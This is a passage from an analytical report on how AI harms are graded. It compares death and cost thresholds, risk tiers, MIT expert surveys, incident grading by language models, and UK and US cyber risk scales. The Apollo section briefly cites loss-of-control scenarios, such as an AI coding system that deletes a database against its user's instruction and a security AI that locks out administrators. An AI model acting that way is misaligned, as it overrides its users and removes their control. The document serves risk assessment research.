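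These sums do not necessarily put a price on a life. Someone who drafts a threshold with "or" may only want to catch both events that kill many people and events that cost a great deal. The US Department of Homeland Security used a threshold of one death or $100 million for some cyberattacks, the same ratio as OpenAI's, without treating the two as equivalent. A high money figure can also keep out many ordinary business failures and software faults, which sometimes cost very large sums.

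The ratio still affects which attacks get attention. An AI-assisted attack on banks that costs $150 billion and kills nobody would fall below OpenAI's threshold, although the loss is 150 times California's figure for property damage and well inside the top British band. A poisoning that kills 2,000 people would exceed it, even if it costs far less. A developer who follows these figures strictly will put more effort into preventing mass deaths than economic damage. That may be the right choice, but the developer should make it deliberately.

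Joining the figures with "or" also means that deaths and damage aren't added together, whatever the ratio between them. An incident that kills 49 people and destroys $990 million of property falls just under both of California's limits, while one that kills 51 people and damages nothing crosses the threshold. Most people would consider the first incident worse. The highest-score rule has the same weakness.

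### The case for several tiers

A threshold also gives no guidance on how safeguards should differ for harms above it. Suppose one model adds a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people, and another adds the same chance of a pandemic that kills 840,000. Both harms are severe by OpenAI's definition. But the first model adds 20 expected deaths a year and the second adds 8,400, which seems a good reason to demand much stronger safeguards for the second.

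*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. The memo came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

Unlike the bands of an impact scale, these tiers reflect likelihood as well as severity. In one of the memo's examples, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm is acceptable but a 95% chance is not, and a 1% chance of a serious harm is acceptable but a 5% chance is not. To apply such a rule, a developer must first define "serious", and an impact scale could provide the definition.

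Caputo and colleagues prefer numbers where the evidence allows them. They consider cybersecurity a good place to start because the field has long managed risk and already has systems for reporting incidents. They expect AI to exploit easy flaws in weak systems before it can break into well-defended ones, so minor harms should appear before major ones. Developers who track only harms above OpenAI's threshold may miss this early warning.

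When nobody can put a sensible number on a risk, the memo recommends tiers based on scenarios. The top tier is the full scenario, and a lower tier is a partial version of it. For an attack on a water company, the top tier might be a region without water for weeks, and a lower tier might be intruders who reach the pump controls but do not stop the supply. If scenarios are also impractical, the memo recommends that developers use tiers based on capability.

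Estimates near a boundary need a margin for error, which the memo calls a safety buffer. Suppose the top tier starts at 1,000 expected deaths and estimates are accurate to within a factor of three. A cautious developer would lower the boundary to about 330, so that a system estimated at 400 deaths gets the strictest safeguards. Caputo and colleagues want larger buffers where measurement is poor and where the harm is more severe.

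Shared tiers would also make it easier to add up the risk from different companies. If ten developers each accept an independent 1% yearly chance of the same kind of catastrophe, society faces a yearly chance of about 9.6%. No single company's framework would show that total. The memo argues that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because competitive pressure gives companies a reason to set the limit too high.

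Tiers have drawbacks. Each extra boundary is another place where assessors can disagree, and placing a system in a tier requires a better estimate than deciding whether it could ever contribute to a disaster.

### Stating a level of risk

A capability threshold, such as a model's ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, specifies no probability. Neither does OpenAI's definition of severe harm. California's law requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk, without specifying a numerical probability.

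Koessler and colleagues discuss a more direct approach, which they call a risk threshold: the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. For example, a company might decide that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. That amount of damage could be defined as a band on an impact scale.

Their main argument is that this measures what society cares about. A capability is only a proxy for harm, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it and how well prepared their targets are. They observe that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and give less thought to how likely that is.

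Risk thresholds also let developers measure different dangers in the same units. A company with one capability threshold for cyberattacks and another for biology may be accepting ten times as much risk in one field as in the other without noticing. If it states both as a yearly chance of more than 1,000 deaths, it can compare them. And if it commits to a limit before seeing the estimate, it will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

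Regulators in other industries often set several limits, one for each size of accident. An extended impact scale would suit this approach. If a developer accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a level 5 event, it would have to divide that chance by five at each higher level to keep the expected number of deaths about the same. The limit for a level 9 event would then be 1 in 6.25 million. With the existing open-ended band, the same limit would apply to 2,000 deaths and to a million.

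How much risk such a limit allows depends heavily on what it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which used to have a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. An AI developer that split biological misuse into ten scenarios and kept the same limit for each would accept up to ten times the total risk. The period a limit covers also matters. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning, but a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon.

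The developer must also choose what to compare the risk with, and the Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A fixed historical standard is clear, but it may hold back a careful company while competitors release models with weaker safeguards. Measuring only the risk a new model adds avoids this problem but allows "risk creep". For example, if the limit is one percentage point per release and each of six releases adds half a point, all six pass and the total risk rises by three points.

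### The problem of estimating the risk

All of this requires estimating the probability, and Koessler and colleagues regard that requirement as the strongest objection to their proposal. Severe AI misuse has produced little data, so estimates have to come from models and expert opinion. The necessary information is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers and weaknesses in national defences.

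One way to improve the estimates is to break an attack into steps and have a different person assess each one. For a biological attack, the steps could be forming the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing enough of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step has less chance to steer the overall result. But the final probability is the product of the five estimates, so if every assessor overestimates by a factor of two, the result is 32 times too high.

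A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors, but they would need considerable expertise. Developers of a general-purpose technology might object that they cannot foresee everything people will do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept this and suggest limiting the rules to certain harms, especially single events that cause large-scale damage.

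Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and industries with far better data have not agreed on an answer. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The strictest limit, from Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, is 100,000 times lower than the loosest, the British limit for transporting dangerous substances.

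For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues do not want risk thresholds to replace capability thresholds yet. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities when deciding whether to release a model. Tests of a model are much more reliable than estimates of what criminals will do with it. But a company that misjudges the risk will still set its capability threshold in the wrong place, and accurate tests will not reveal the mistake.

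## What happened when AI researchers adopted such scales?

Some researchers have applied national thresholds and impact scales to AI. Apollo Research used a dollar figure from the US assessment to sort loss-of-control events. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked experts to grade 24 AI risks on a five-level scale, and a related MIT project uses a language model to grade real incidents. Others have tried to express the harm from AI misuse in dollars per year.

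### A billion-dollar line for loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways people cannot reliably direct or stop. Unlike misuse, it does not require anyone to intend harm, but anyone grading the harm must still decide how severe it is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo (2025) found that official definitions disagree about severity. A broad reading of the definition in the EU's code of practice would include a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything.

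They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to find out what researchers usually mean by the term. They looked for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome and that fitted at least one of four official definitions. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost.

They then proposed three categories. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. They set the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion, which is the US threshold for a cyberattack on data, $1 billion in 2011, adjusted for inflation.

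They placed each cost on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is $1 and 100 is $550 trillion, roughly their estimate for extinction:

position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

For the threshold this gives 100 × 9.146 ÷ 14.740, or 62. Some of their scenarios come out as follows:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Position |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals from financial systems | $3 billion | 64 |
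| AI email assistants make Americans more anxious | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| Long blackouts in the US and the EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| A security AI locks administrators out of US infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The threshold is only about 1/390,000 of the top figure, so its position of 62 doesn't mean it is well over half the way to extinction. The position is high mainly because the scale starts at $1, which puts the halfway point at about $23 million. If the scale started at $1 million, the same threshold would be at 36. The positions are useful for putting very different costs on one chart, but they don't measure how close an event is to catastrophe.

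Many of the cost estimates are rough. For the security AI, Stix and colleagues imagined a hurricane hitting the whole United States. Their low figure, $1.28 trillion, scales up the damage from Hurricane Sandy, and their high figure, $25.4 trillion, scales up the damage from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico. This twentyfold range spans only nine points on the chart. Their extinction estimate averages the world's total wealth with an older calculation that valued each life at $50,000. New York's original threshold, which paired 100 deaths or serious injuries with $1 billion, implies $10 million per death or serious injury, 200 times as much.

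### Was it the right threshold?

Any other threshold below $3 billion would have sorted the 12 scenarios the same way, with eight in the bounded category and four in the strict one. The least costly scenario comes to $3 billion in the detailed estimates, though a footnote gives the bottom of the range as $30 billion. Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers reserve "loss of control" for events above the threshold. The evidence for this is weak, because they could not estimate costs for the other 28 scenarios, and they had chosen works about the implications of future AI progress, which are more likely to describe disasters than mishaps.

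The threshold matters much more for real events. Suppose an AI system running a water-treatment plant makes an error that kills 20 people and costs $200 million. Under the 2011 US rules, a cyberattack with physical effects counted as a national-level event if it caused one death or $100 million in losses, so an attack that did the same damage would qualify on both counts. On Apollo's scale, the accident scores 56, which makes it a deviation, a category meant for "a small degree of harm or inconvenience". Stix and colleagues deliberately chose the highest economic threshold in the US assessment, but the government had written that threshold for attacks on data, where deaths are less likely.

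The chart plots severity against persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. The scenarios rarely say how long the harm would take to stop, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes. They argue that longer events tend to cost more, citing evidence from blackouts, heatwaves and recessions. But this puts every scenario on the diagonal, so the chart cannot show an event that is very costly but ends quickly.

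Two of the researchers' own scenarios score only two points apart, although the AI system that steals $3 billion could finish within hours and people would take years to notice the effect of the email assistants. The email score is based on one year of medical costs, which come to $6.3 billion for an extra 2.74 million American adults with an anxiety disorder at $2,305 each. Ten years of these costs would total $63 billion and score 73. The US assessment would have excluded this scenario because it has no clear beginning or end.

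### Five levels for 24 AI risks

In the MIT survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated risks on a full scale instead of against a single threshold. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

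For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the survey, publishes the full definitions, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | minor injuries at most | brief, local disruption at most | under $10,000 |
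| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | moderate to significant local disruption | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | widespread regional disruption, up to failure of a critical service | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | regional to national collapse | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | continental to global collapse | $100 billion or more |

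If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion and killed nobody would therefore be rated catastrophic.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards. For weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to AI misuse, the average estimate was 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). It fell to 12% in a scenario where organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. In that scenario, the experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

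The experts may well be right to worry, but a 21% chance of "catastrophic" harm is not a 21% chance of a million deaths, because under the highest-level rule any of the ten kinds of harm could lead to that rating. The money limit is much easier to reach than the death limit. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death. The same calculation for the top British band gives £10 million, about 130 times as much.

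It is also unclear whether experts were grading one event or all the harm from a risk over five years. The survey question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur" in that period, which allows either reading. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence. If AI accounted for just 4% of that cost over five years, its share would be $100 billion. An expert who added up losses this way could reasonably give a high probability without expecting any single disaster.

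Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the levels could move some risks across the 10% line. They also note that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasting, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than others. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of these tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the numbers do not directly contradict the survey.

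Readers also cannot add the 24 results together, because the risks are probably correlated and some overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, this could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the experts never estimated this combined chance.

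### How wide is "severe"?

At first, each financial limit is a hundred times the one before. The "severe" band for physical harm covers a ten-thousandfold range, from about 100 casualties, where the "substantial" band ends, to a million deaths. An attack that killed 150 people would fall in the same band as a pandemic that killed 840,000. If the British scale were extended upwards in its existing steps, those two events would be six levels apart.

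This makes the survey's scale poor at separating the harms that developers and lawmakers have written thresholds for. OpenAI's definition of severe harm falls in level 4 at 2,000 deaths but in level 5 at a loss of $200 billion. California's threshold is split in the same way, with 51 deaths rated substantial (level 3) and a loss of just over $1 billion rated severe (level 4).

The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion. After six experts tested the scale before the survey, Saeri and colleagues raised that threshold to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They did not raise the top of the severe level to match, so a $50 billion loss has no level, although the Frontier Model Forum calls a loss of that size large-scale economic damage.

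Average severity scores can also hide a large expected loss, as the British averages for grouped risks do. An average treats the steps between levels as equal, but each level represents at least 100 times the financial loss of the one below. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks the same mean severity as competition between AI developers or states, 3.49 out of 5, but they gave the first a 21% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%.

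Other researchers are building on these averages. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares them with the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge. It finds no clear relationship between how severe experts consider a risk and how often companies acknowledge it. In the scenario with pragmatic safeguards, the rank correlation was −0.26 (confidence interval −0.65 to 0.20). This may reflect a real failure of disclosure, but the severity ranking depends partly on how the five levels are spaced.

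### Grading incidents with a language model

The survey team adapted its scale from one that Mylius (2025) developed in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* to grade incidents that had already happened. Mylius's scale is now part of MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to grade reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*.

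In the version that Mylius describes, the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. It then grades each harm from that list alone, in a separate request, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misjudge severity. The current scale, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation were added to the original ten.

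Most of the ratings are low. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from June 2026, when the data had ten categories. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were at level 1 and only ten at level 5. Toxic or malicious content was the category most skewed towards high ratings. Ratings for infrastructure and the environment were almost all at the bottom of the scale. An older summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, mentions only one incident with direct environmental damage above negligible.

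An incident rated low for one type of harm may still have been severe in another. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a fatal accident with a delivery robot would normally be rated negligible for privacy. The ten top ratings for financial harm are worth checking by hand. Level 5 on the survey's version of the scale means a loss of at least $100 billion, and even the earlier threshold of $10 billion would be extraordinary for one incident. Some of these ratings may reflect a fall in a company's share price or a report that totals losses across an industry.

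Giudici and colleagues used the ratings to look for harms that might need more attention, and environmental harm ranked first. Their index measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels. Environmental harm scored 0.461, just below the 0.462 it would have scored if every incident had the lowest rating. It ranked first because the tracker had recorded almost none of it. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't indicate greater severity, which makes the index a doubtful guide to priorities.

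The incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or widespread ones. The count can rise because journalists are paying more attention or more people are using AI, even if each use is no more dangerous.

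Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the same database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the entries described individual people, but the others included a company's statement about its users as a whole. If the database's editors had divided the same events into entries differently, the severity ratings would have changed.

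### How accurate are the ratings?

Mylius's first spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. These gaps can be large, because one level on the survey's money scale can mean a hundredfold difference in loss.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful check. Two reviewers independently graded ten incidents on ten kinds of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final set. The researchers compared the ratings of eight language models with this set.

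The two human raters did not agree very well. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The measure penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and researchers usually call 0.31 "fair". Several of the models scored at least as high against the agreed ratings.

That is encouraging for the use of language models, but it is a low standard to meet. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because the researchers compared each model with ratings the two reviewers had agreed on, but compared the reviewers only with each other. Either reviewer would probably have come closer to the joint ratings, which both had helped write, than to the other reviewer's. The team describes ten incidents as a small sample, and a larger study is planned.

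The disagreement among human reviewers may be the more important finding for threat modellers. These reviewers had the same reports and instructions, and they were reading about events that had already happened. People who grade attacks that nobody has carried out have less evidence to work from.

### Estimating misuse in dollars

Anterola and colleagues did not use bands for cyber misuse. They wanted a minimum threshold that all the large AI developers could share, so they tried to convert the companies' differently worded thresholds into expected harm per year. To estimate an AI system's marginal contribution, they multiplied the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success for each type of attack, once with AI and once without it, and took the difference.

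Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected cost is $200 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 15%, the cost rises by $250 million to $450 million. Anterola and colleagues also assume in their main calculation that AI doesn't change the harm per success, so all the added harm comes from terms that an impact scale leaves out, such as the number of attempts and the success rate.

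They then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if the general public can use the model through the company's servers, and lower if only vetted customers can. It can exceed 1 if the weights are openly downloadable, because users can then remove the safeguards.

The researchers used the $1 billion in California's law as their benchmark. They calculated that a developer whose model could carry out a complete network attack would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion. Dividing $1 billion by 1.5% gives the harm they expect public access to add, about $67 billion a year.

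They make clear that nearly every input is their own assumption. The result is also proportional to the estimate of global cybercrime costs, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at $100 billion, public access would add about $13 billion of harm, so their conclusion about public access holds despite a large error in that estimate, though it would not hold if every assumption were that far off at once.

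The benchmark fits poorly because California's $1 billion threshold applies to property damage or loss in a single incident, while the $67 billion is a yearly total for all attacks. If that total came from 10,000 ransomware attacks costing $6.7 million each, none would come close to the legal threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a reference point.

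A model would cross their proposed threshold by completing AISI's 32-step company network, "The Last Ones", often enough for the lower confidence limit on its success rate to be above zero. The threshold does not depend on the dollar estimate. They chose this rule so that one lucky run would not be enough, but under their method a single success in ten attempts already gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. The leading models have already crossed the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the network in two of ten attempts in the spring of 2026, and later models have completed harder networks.

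Such models are often based on less evidence than readers might assume from their output. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, but Anterola and colleagues point out that human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of them, the ransomware attack on a smaller firm. Language models produced the estimates for the other eight.

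Anterola and colleagues tried the same method for biological misuse, but decided that the evidence was too thin to support any number, so they used the method to list the missing data. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers run "uplift" studies partly because there are no reliable estimates of how likely rare, extreme attacks are. These studies test how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. They can show that a model makes an attacker more capable, but do not estimate how many people would die.

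### What the borrowers left behind

When Mylius published the incident scale in 2025, he specified that its levels were meant to compare incidents within one kind of harm. He did not claim that level 3 for privacy was as bad as level 3 for deaths. The tracker fits this use, since it rates each category separately. However, experts answering the survey were told to take the highest level across all ten categories, which works only if the levels are comparable between categories.

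The harms grouped at each level are clearly not equivalent. Level 2 includes both a financial loss of $10,000 and election interference or widespread misinformation campaigns. Level 3 includes both a single death and a privacy breach that identifies a million people. Saeri and colleagues admit that, at the top level, permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say they needed a common scale to compare such different risks, used the best one they could find, and would need a separate study to make its levels equivalent. That is a fair defence of the survey, but it doesn't justify quoting the survey's percentages without the scale's definitions.

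The survey also changed what the scale measured. Mylius had designed it for single incidents, for which $10 billion is an enormous loss. Experts used it to rate the total harm from a risk over several years, for which $10 billion turned out to be ordinary, so the team had to raise the limit. Anterola and colleagues made the same kind of change when they compared a single-incident figure from California's law with a yearly total.

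Severity labels cause similar trouble. An older set of ratings in the AI Incident Database has 46 negligible incidents, 19 minor, 12 moderate and six severe, with 16 unclear. "Severe" in that set can mean that a small number of people were killed or gravely injured, or nearly were, while in the MIT survey it starts at mass casualties. Combining the two sets by label would put a near miss involving three people in the same band as hundreds of thousands of deaths.

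Apollo's case is different because Stix and colleagues explained where their figure came from and which type of attack it covered. But they could not borrow the judgement behind it, which had led the US government to set different thresholds for different hazards. To apply the same reasoning to loss of control, Apollo would have needed at least two thresholds, one for AI systems that can only damage data and a much lower one for systems that can injure people.

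## How can disruption to essential services be graded in a cyber misuse scenario?

In 2024 a cyberattack disrupted Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. The attack led to delayed medical procedures, cancelled appointments and blood shortages, according to Computer Weekly. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyberattacks, put the cost at between £100 million and £1 billion and rated the attack two out of five. That whole range is below Apollo Research's threshold of $1.4 billion (about £1.1 billion).

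Death counts understate the harm from a cyberattack on essential services because deaths are hard to trace to the attack. The British register's 2020 edition counted only deaths "directly attributable to the incident", so a patient who dies months after a postponed scan may never be counted.

Financial cost understates disruption to essential services because these services cost little compared with the trouble of going without them. If a household pays £1.60 a day for water, a ten-day outage for 200,000 households means £3.2 million of unsold water, which is minor on the British cost scale. Assessors can add the losses of local businesses, but the total still leaves out most of the hardship for families who have to carry water home in buckets, because they lose very little money.

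### A cyber scale based on money

The Cyber Monitoring Centre grades events on a grid of financial loss against the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 from their UK operations (IT Brew, 2025). Financial loss includes business interruption, response costs and extortion, but not regulatory fines. An event that costs more than £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organisations, about 2.5% of British businesses, is in category 5.

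The centre assessed two major events in 2025, according to RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre*. It treated a pair of ransomware attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as the first event. National Technology's *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event* gives the estimated cost as £270 million to £440 million. The second event stopped the assembly lines of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that it harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, many in the car industry's supply chain. BusinessCloud gives the estimated cost as £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, depending on how quickly the company recovered.

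| Attack | Estimated cost | Centre's category | British cost band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synnovis | £100 million to £1 billion | 2 | 3 (moderate) |
| Marks & Spencer and Co-op | £270 million to £440 million | 2 | 3 (moderate) |
| Jaguar Land Rover | £1.9 billion | 3 | 4 (significant) |

The centre therefore puts the attack on blood testing in the same category as the attack on two retailers, and below the one on a carmaker. This is reasonable for its purpose. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*, by someone who helped lead the project, explains that small firms can fail while they wait for insurers to settle disputes over who was behind an attack. A standard financial category should make such disputes easier to resolve, but it is not a measure of overall harm.

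The second axis doesn't fix this, because it counts organisations rather than people and so leaves out a household without water. A café that loses £300 a day would count after four days but not after one, so the £1,000 test reflects the length of an outage only indirectly.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives services more weight in the categories it uses to organise the response to an attack. Its top category, a national cyber emergency, covers attacks that cause sustained disruption of essential services or affect national security, and that lead to severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. The definition doesn't specify how many people must be affected or for how many days, so two assessors could easily disagree about whether a three-day outage was "sustained".

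### People and hours

The most detailed indicators that the UK government has published for lost services appear to be those in HM Government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* (2020). They cover healthcare and electricity:

| Level | Health and care services lost | Electricity lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of the population for 6 hours | more than 10,000 people for over 18 hours |
| 2 | 2% for 12 hours | more than 100,000 people for over 18 hours |
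| 3 | 10% for 12 hours | more than 300,000 consumers for over 18 hours |
| 4 | 20% for 7 days | 1 million people for over 18 hours |
| 5 | 40% for 30 days | the whole country for any period, or a region for over a week |

The indicators account for the three things a scale for lost service needs: how many people lose the service, for how long, and which service it is. A loss of healthcare counts after six hours and a loss of electricity only after 18, presumably because some patients cannot wait, while most homes can manage an evening without power. However, a loss of healthcare must affect about 13 million people to reach level 4, while a loss of electricity need only affect a million. Few of those 13 million would need a doctor that week, whereas nearly everyone uses electricity every day.

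The steps are uneven. One way to measure them is in person-days, which are the number of people affected multiplied by the number of days. For a population of 67 million, the healthcare indicators work out at roughly:

- level 1: 170,000 person-days
- level 2: 670,000
- level 3: 3.4 million
- level 4: 94 million
- level 5: 800 million

Disruption increases fivefold from level 2 to level 3, but 28-fold from level 3 to level 4. An assessor would have to decide which level to assign to a three-day loss of healthcare for 10% of the population, or 20 million person-days.

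HM Government noted that some risks were rated higher on individual impacts than they were overall, so a level 5 loss of electricity did not automatically make a risk catastrophic. There was no indicator for water.

### Two ratings for losing water

The government's scenario for a water failure, at least before 2026, was a sudden regional loss of piped water, or contamination that would leave the water unsafe even after boiling. In the Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water*, one or more treatment works fail and the network has little capacity to bring in water from elsewhere. Water companies in England plan to provide water by tanker or in bottles within 24 hours.

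When the UK government raised the risk of water failure to the catastrophic level in 2026, it cited the effects on essential services and did not mention a higher estimate of deaths or costs. If that is the full explanation, the effects on services were enough on their own to raise the overall score. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) points out that water failure and a pandemic are now the two most severe risks in the register when impact and likelihood are considered together.

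The same edition has a new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure. In Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the scenario, attackers get into the systems that run a water company's equipment and release destructive malware, and the company can no longer monitor or control those systems. A large population suffers major disruption to its water and wastewater services. Recovery could take several months, and some people could die. The government rates this as moderate, two levels below the water failure.

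The difference is puzzling if the ratings describe what happens to customers, since the cyberattack seems to disrupt their supply for at least as long. The government does not appear to have explained it, but it also gave two very different ratings to the same electricity blackout, which suggests a reason. In the 2023 register, the worst case for a cyberattack on the electricity system was a total failure of the national grid. The Record noted at the time that the government rated such a failure as catastrophic when assessing it as a separate risk, but rated cyberattacks on infrastructure as moderate.

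This is probably because grouped risks are averaged, as the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* confirms for the attack on electricity. If the new water entry belongs to the same group, readers can infer little about the attack on water itself from its "moderate" rating.

Part of the difference could still be real, because malware may leave pipes and pumps intact, and staff can sometimes run them by hand. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes an attack that forced a water system to stop pumping at one station for a time and operate manually. *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready* (Noyes, 2026) reports that when attackers interfered with a pump at the water plant in Braham, Minnesota, in July 2026, workers isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes. A burst main or a flooded treatment works usually takes longer to repair.

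The government has become less confident that services recover quickly from cyberattacks. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that the 2020 register expected an attack to affect essential services for less than 12 hours, while the 2023 edition accepted that recovery could take months in some cases. The 2023 edition also found that damage from a sophisticated cyberattack on electricity might be quicker to repair than damage from conventional weapons, but that the cyberattack might do more harm to other services.

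It is safer for a threat model to grade an AI-assisted attack by its consequences. If the attack cuts off piped water to a whole region, the water-failure entry is the better comparison, whatever caused the outage. If staff restore the supply by hand within hours, even a "moderate" rating is probably too high.

### What the US assessment could not estimate

American officials had difficulty estimating the harm from cyberattacks. *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a US working draft from July 2015, includes the unclassified analysis of cyberattacks from 2011. That analysis lists deaths, injuries and direct economic loss as "Not determined" for attacks on both data and physical infrastructure.

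The project team wrote that it could not obtain "defensible estimates" for attacks on data. The harm depended on which system the attackers hit, how resilient the network was and what backups existed. Harm from attacks on infrastructure also varied by sector, and private companies owned about 85% of the infrastructure. The missing figures also left a gap in the estimates of psychological distress, because the formula for distress needs numbers of deaths and injuries.

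The team estimated how many people would have to leave home for two days or longer. For attacks on data, its estimate was zero. For attacks on infrastructure, its low estimate was zero and its best estimate was 400, but it could not determine a high estimate. Four hundred is a small number for a category whose examples included attacks on the electric grid, a dam or the water system.

Intelligence experts also estimated how often attacks would cross the national-level thresholds, but those estimates are classified. The public version therefore defines a national-level cyberattack without indicating how much harm one would cause.

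By 2015 the department was assessing cyberattacks only qualitatively. It had a measurable threshold for a physical attack on the power grid, three hours without power in a metropolitan area, but no equivalent for a cyberattack that caused the same blackout.

The grid threshold suggests a way around the missing estimates, because engineers can often judge how many customers depend on a substation or treatment works and roughly how long a repair would take, even if nobody can predict how many people would die. But officials still have to decide how long an outage must last to count. In a city of a million people, three hours without power is 125,000 person-days, which would meet the American threshold but none of the British indicators from 2020. The British indicators covered only outages of more than 18 hours, apart from a national blackout or a regional one lasting more than a week.

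### Multiplying reach by duration

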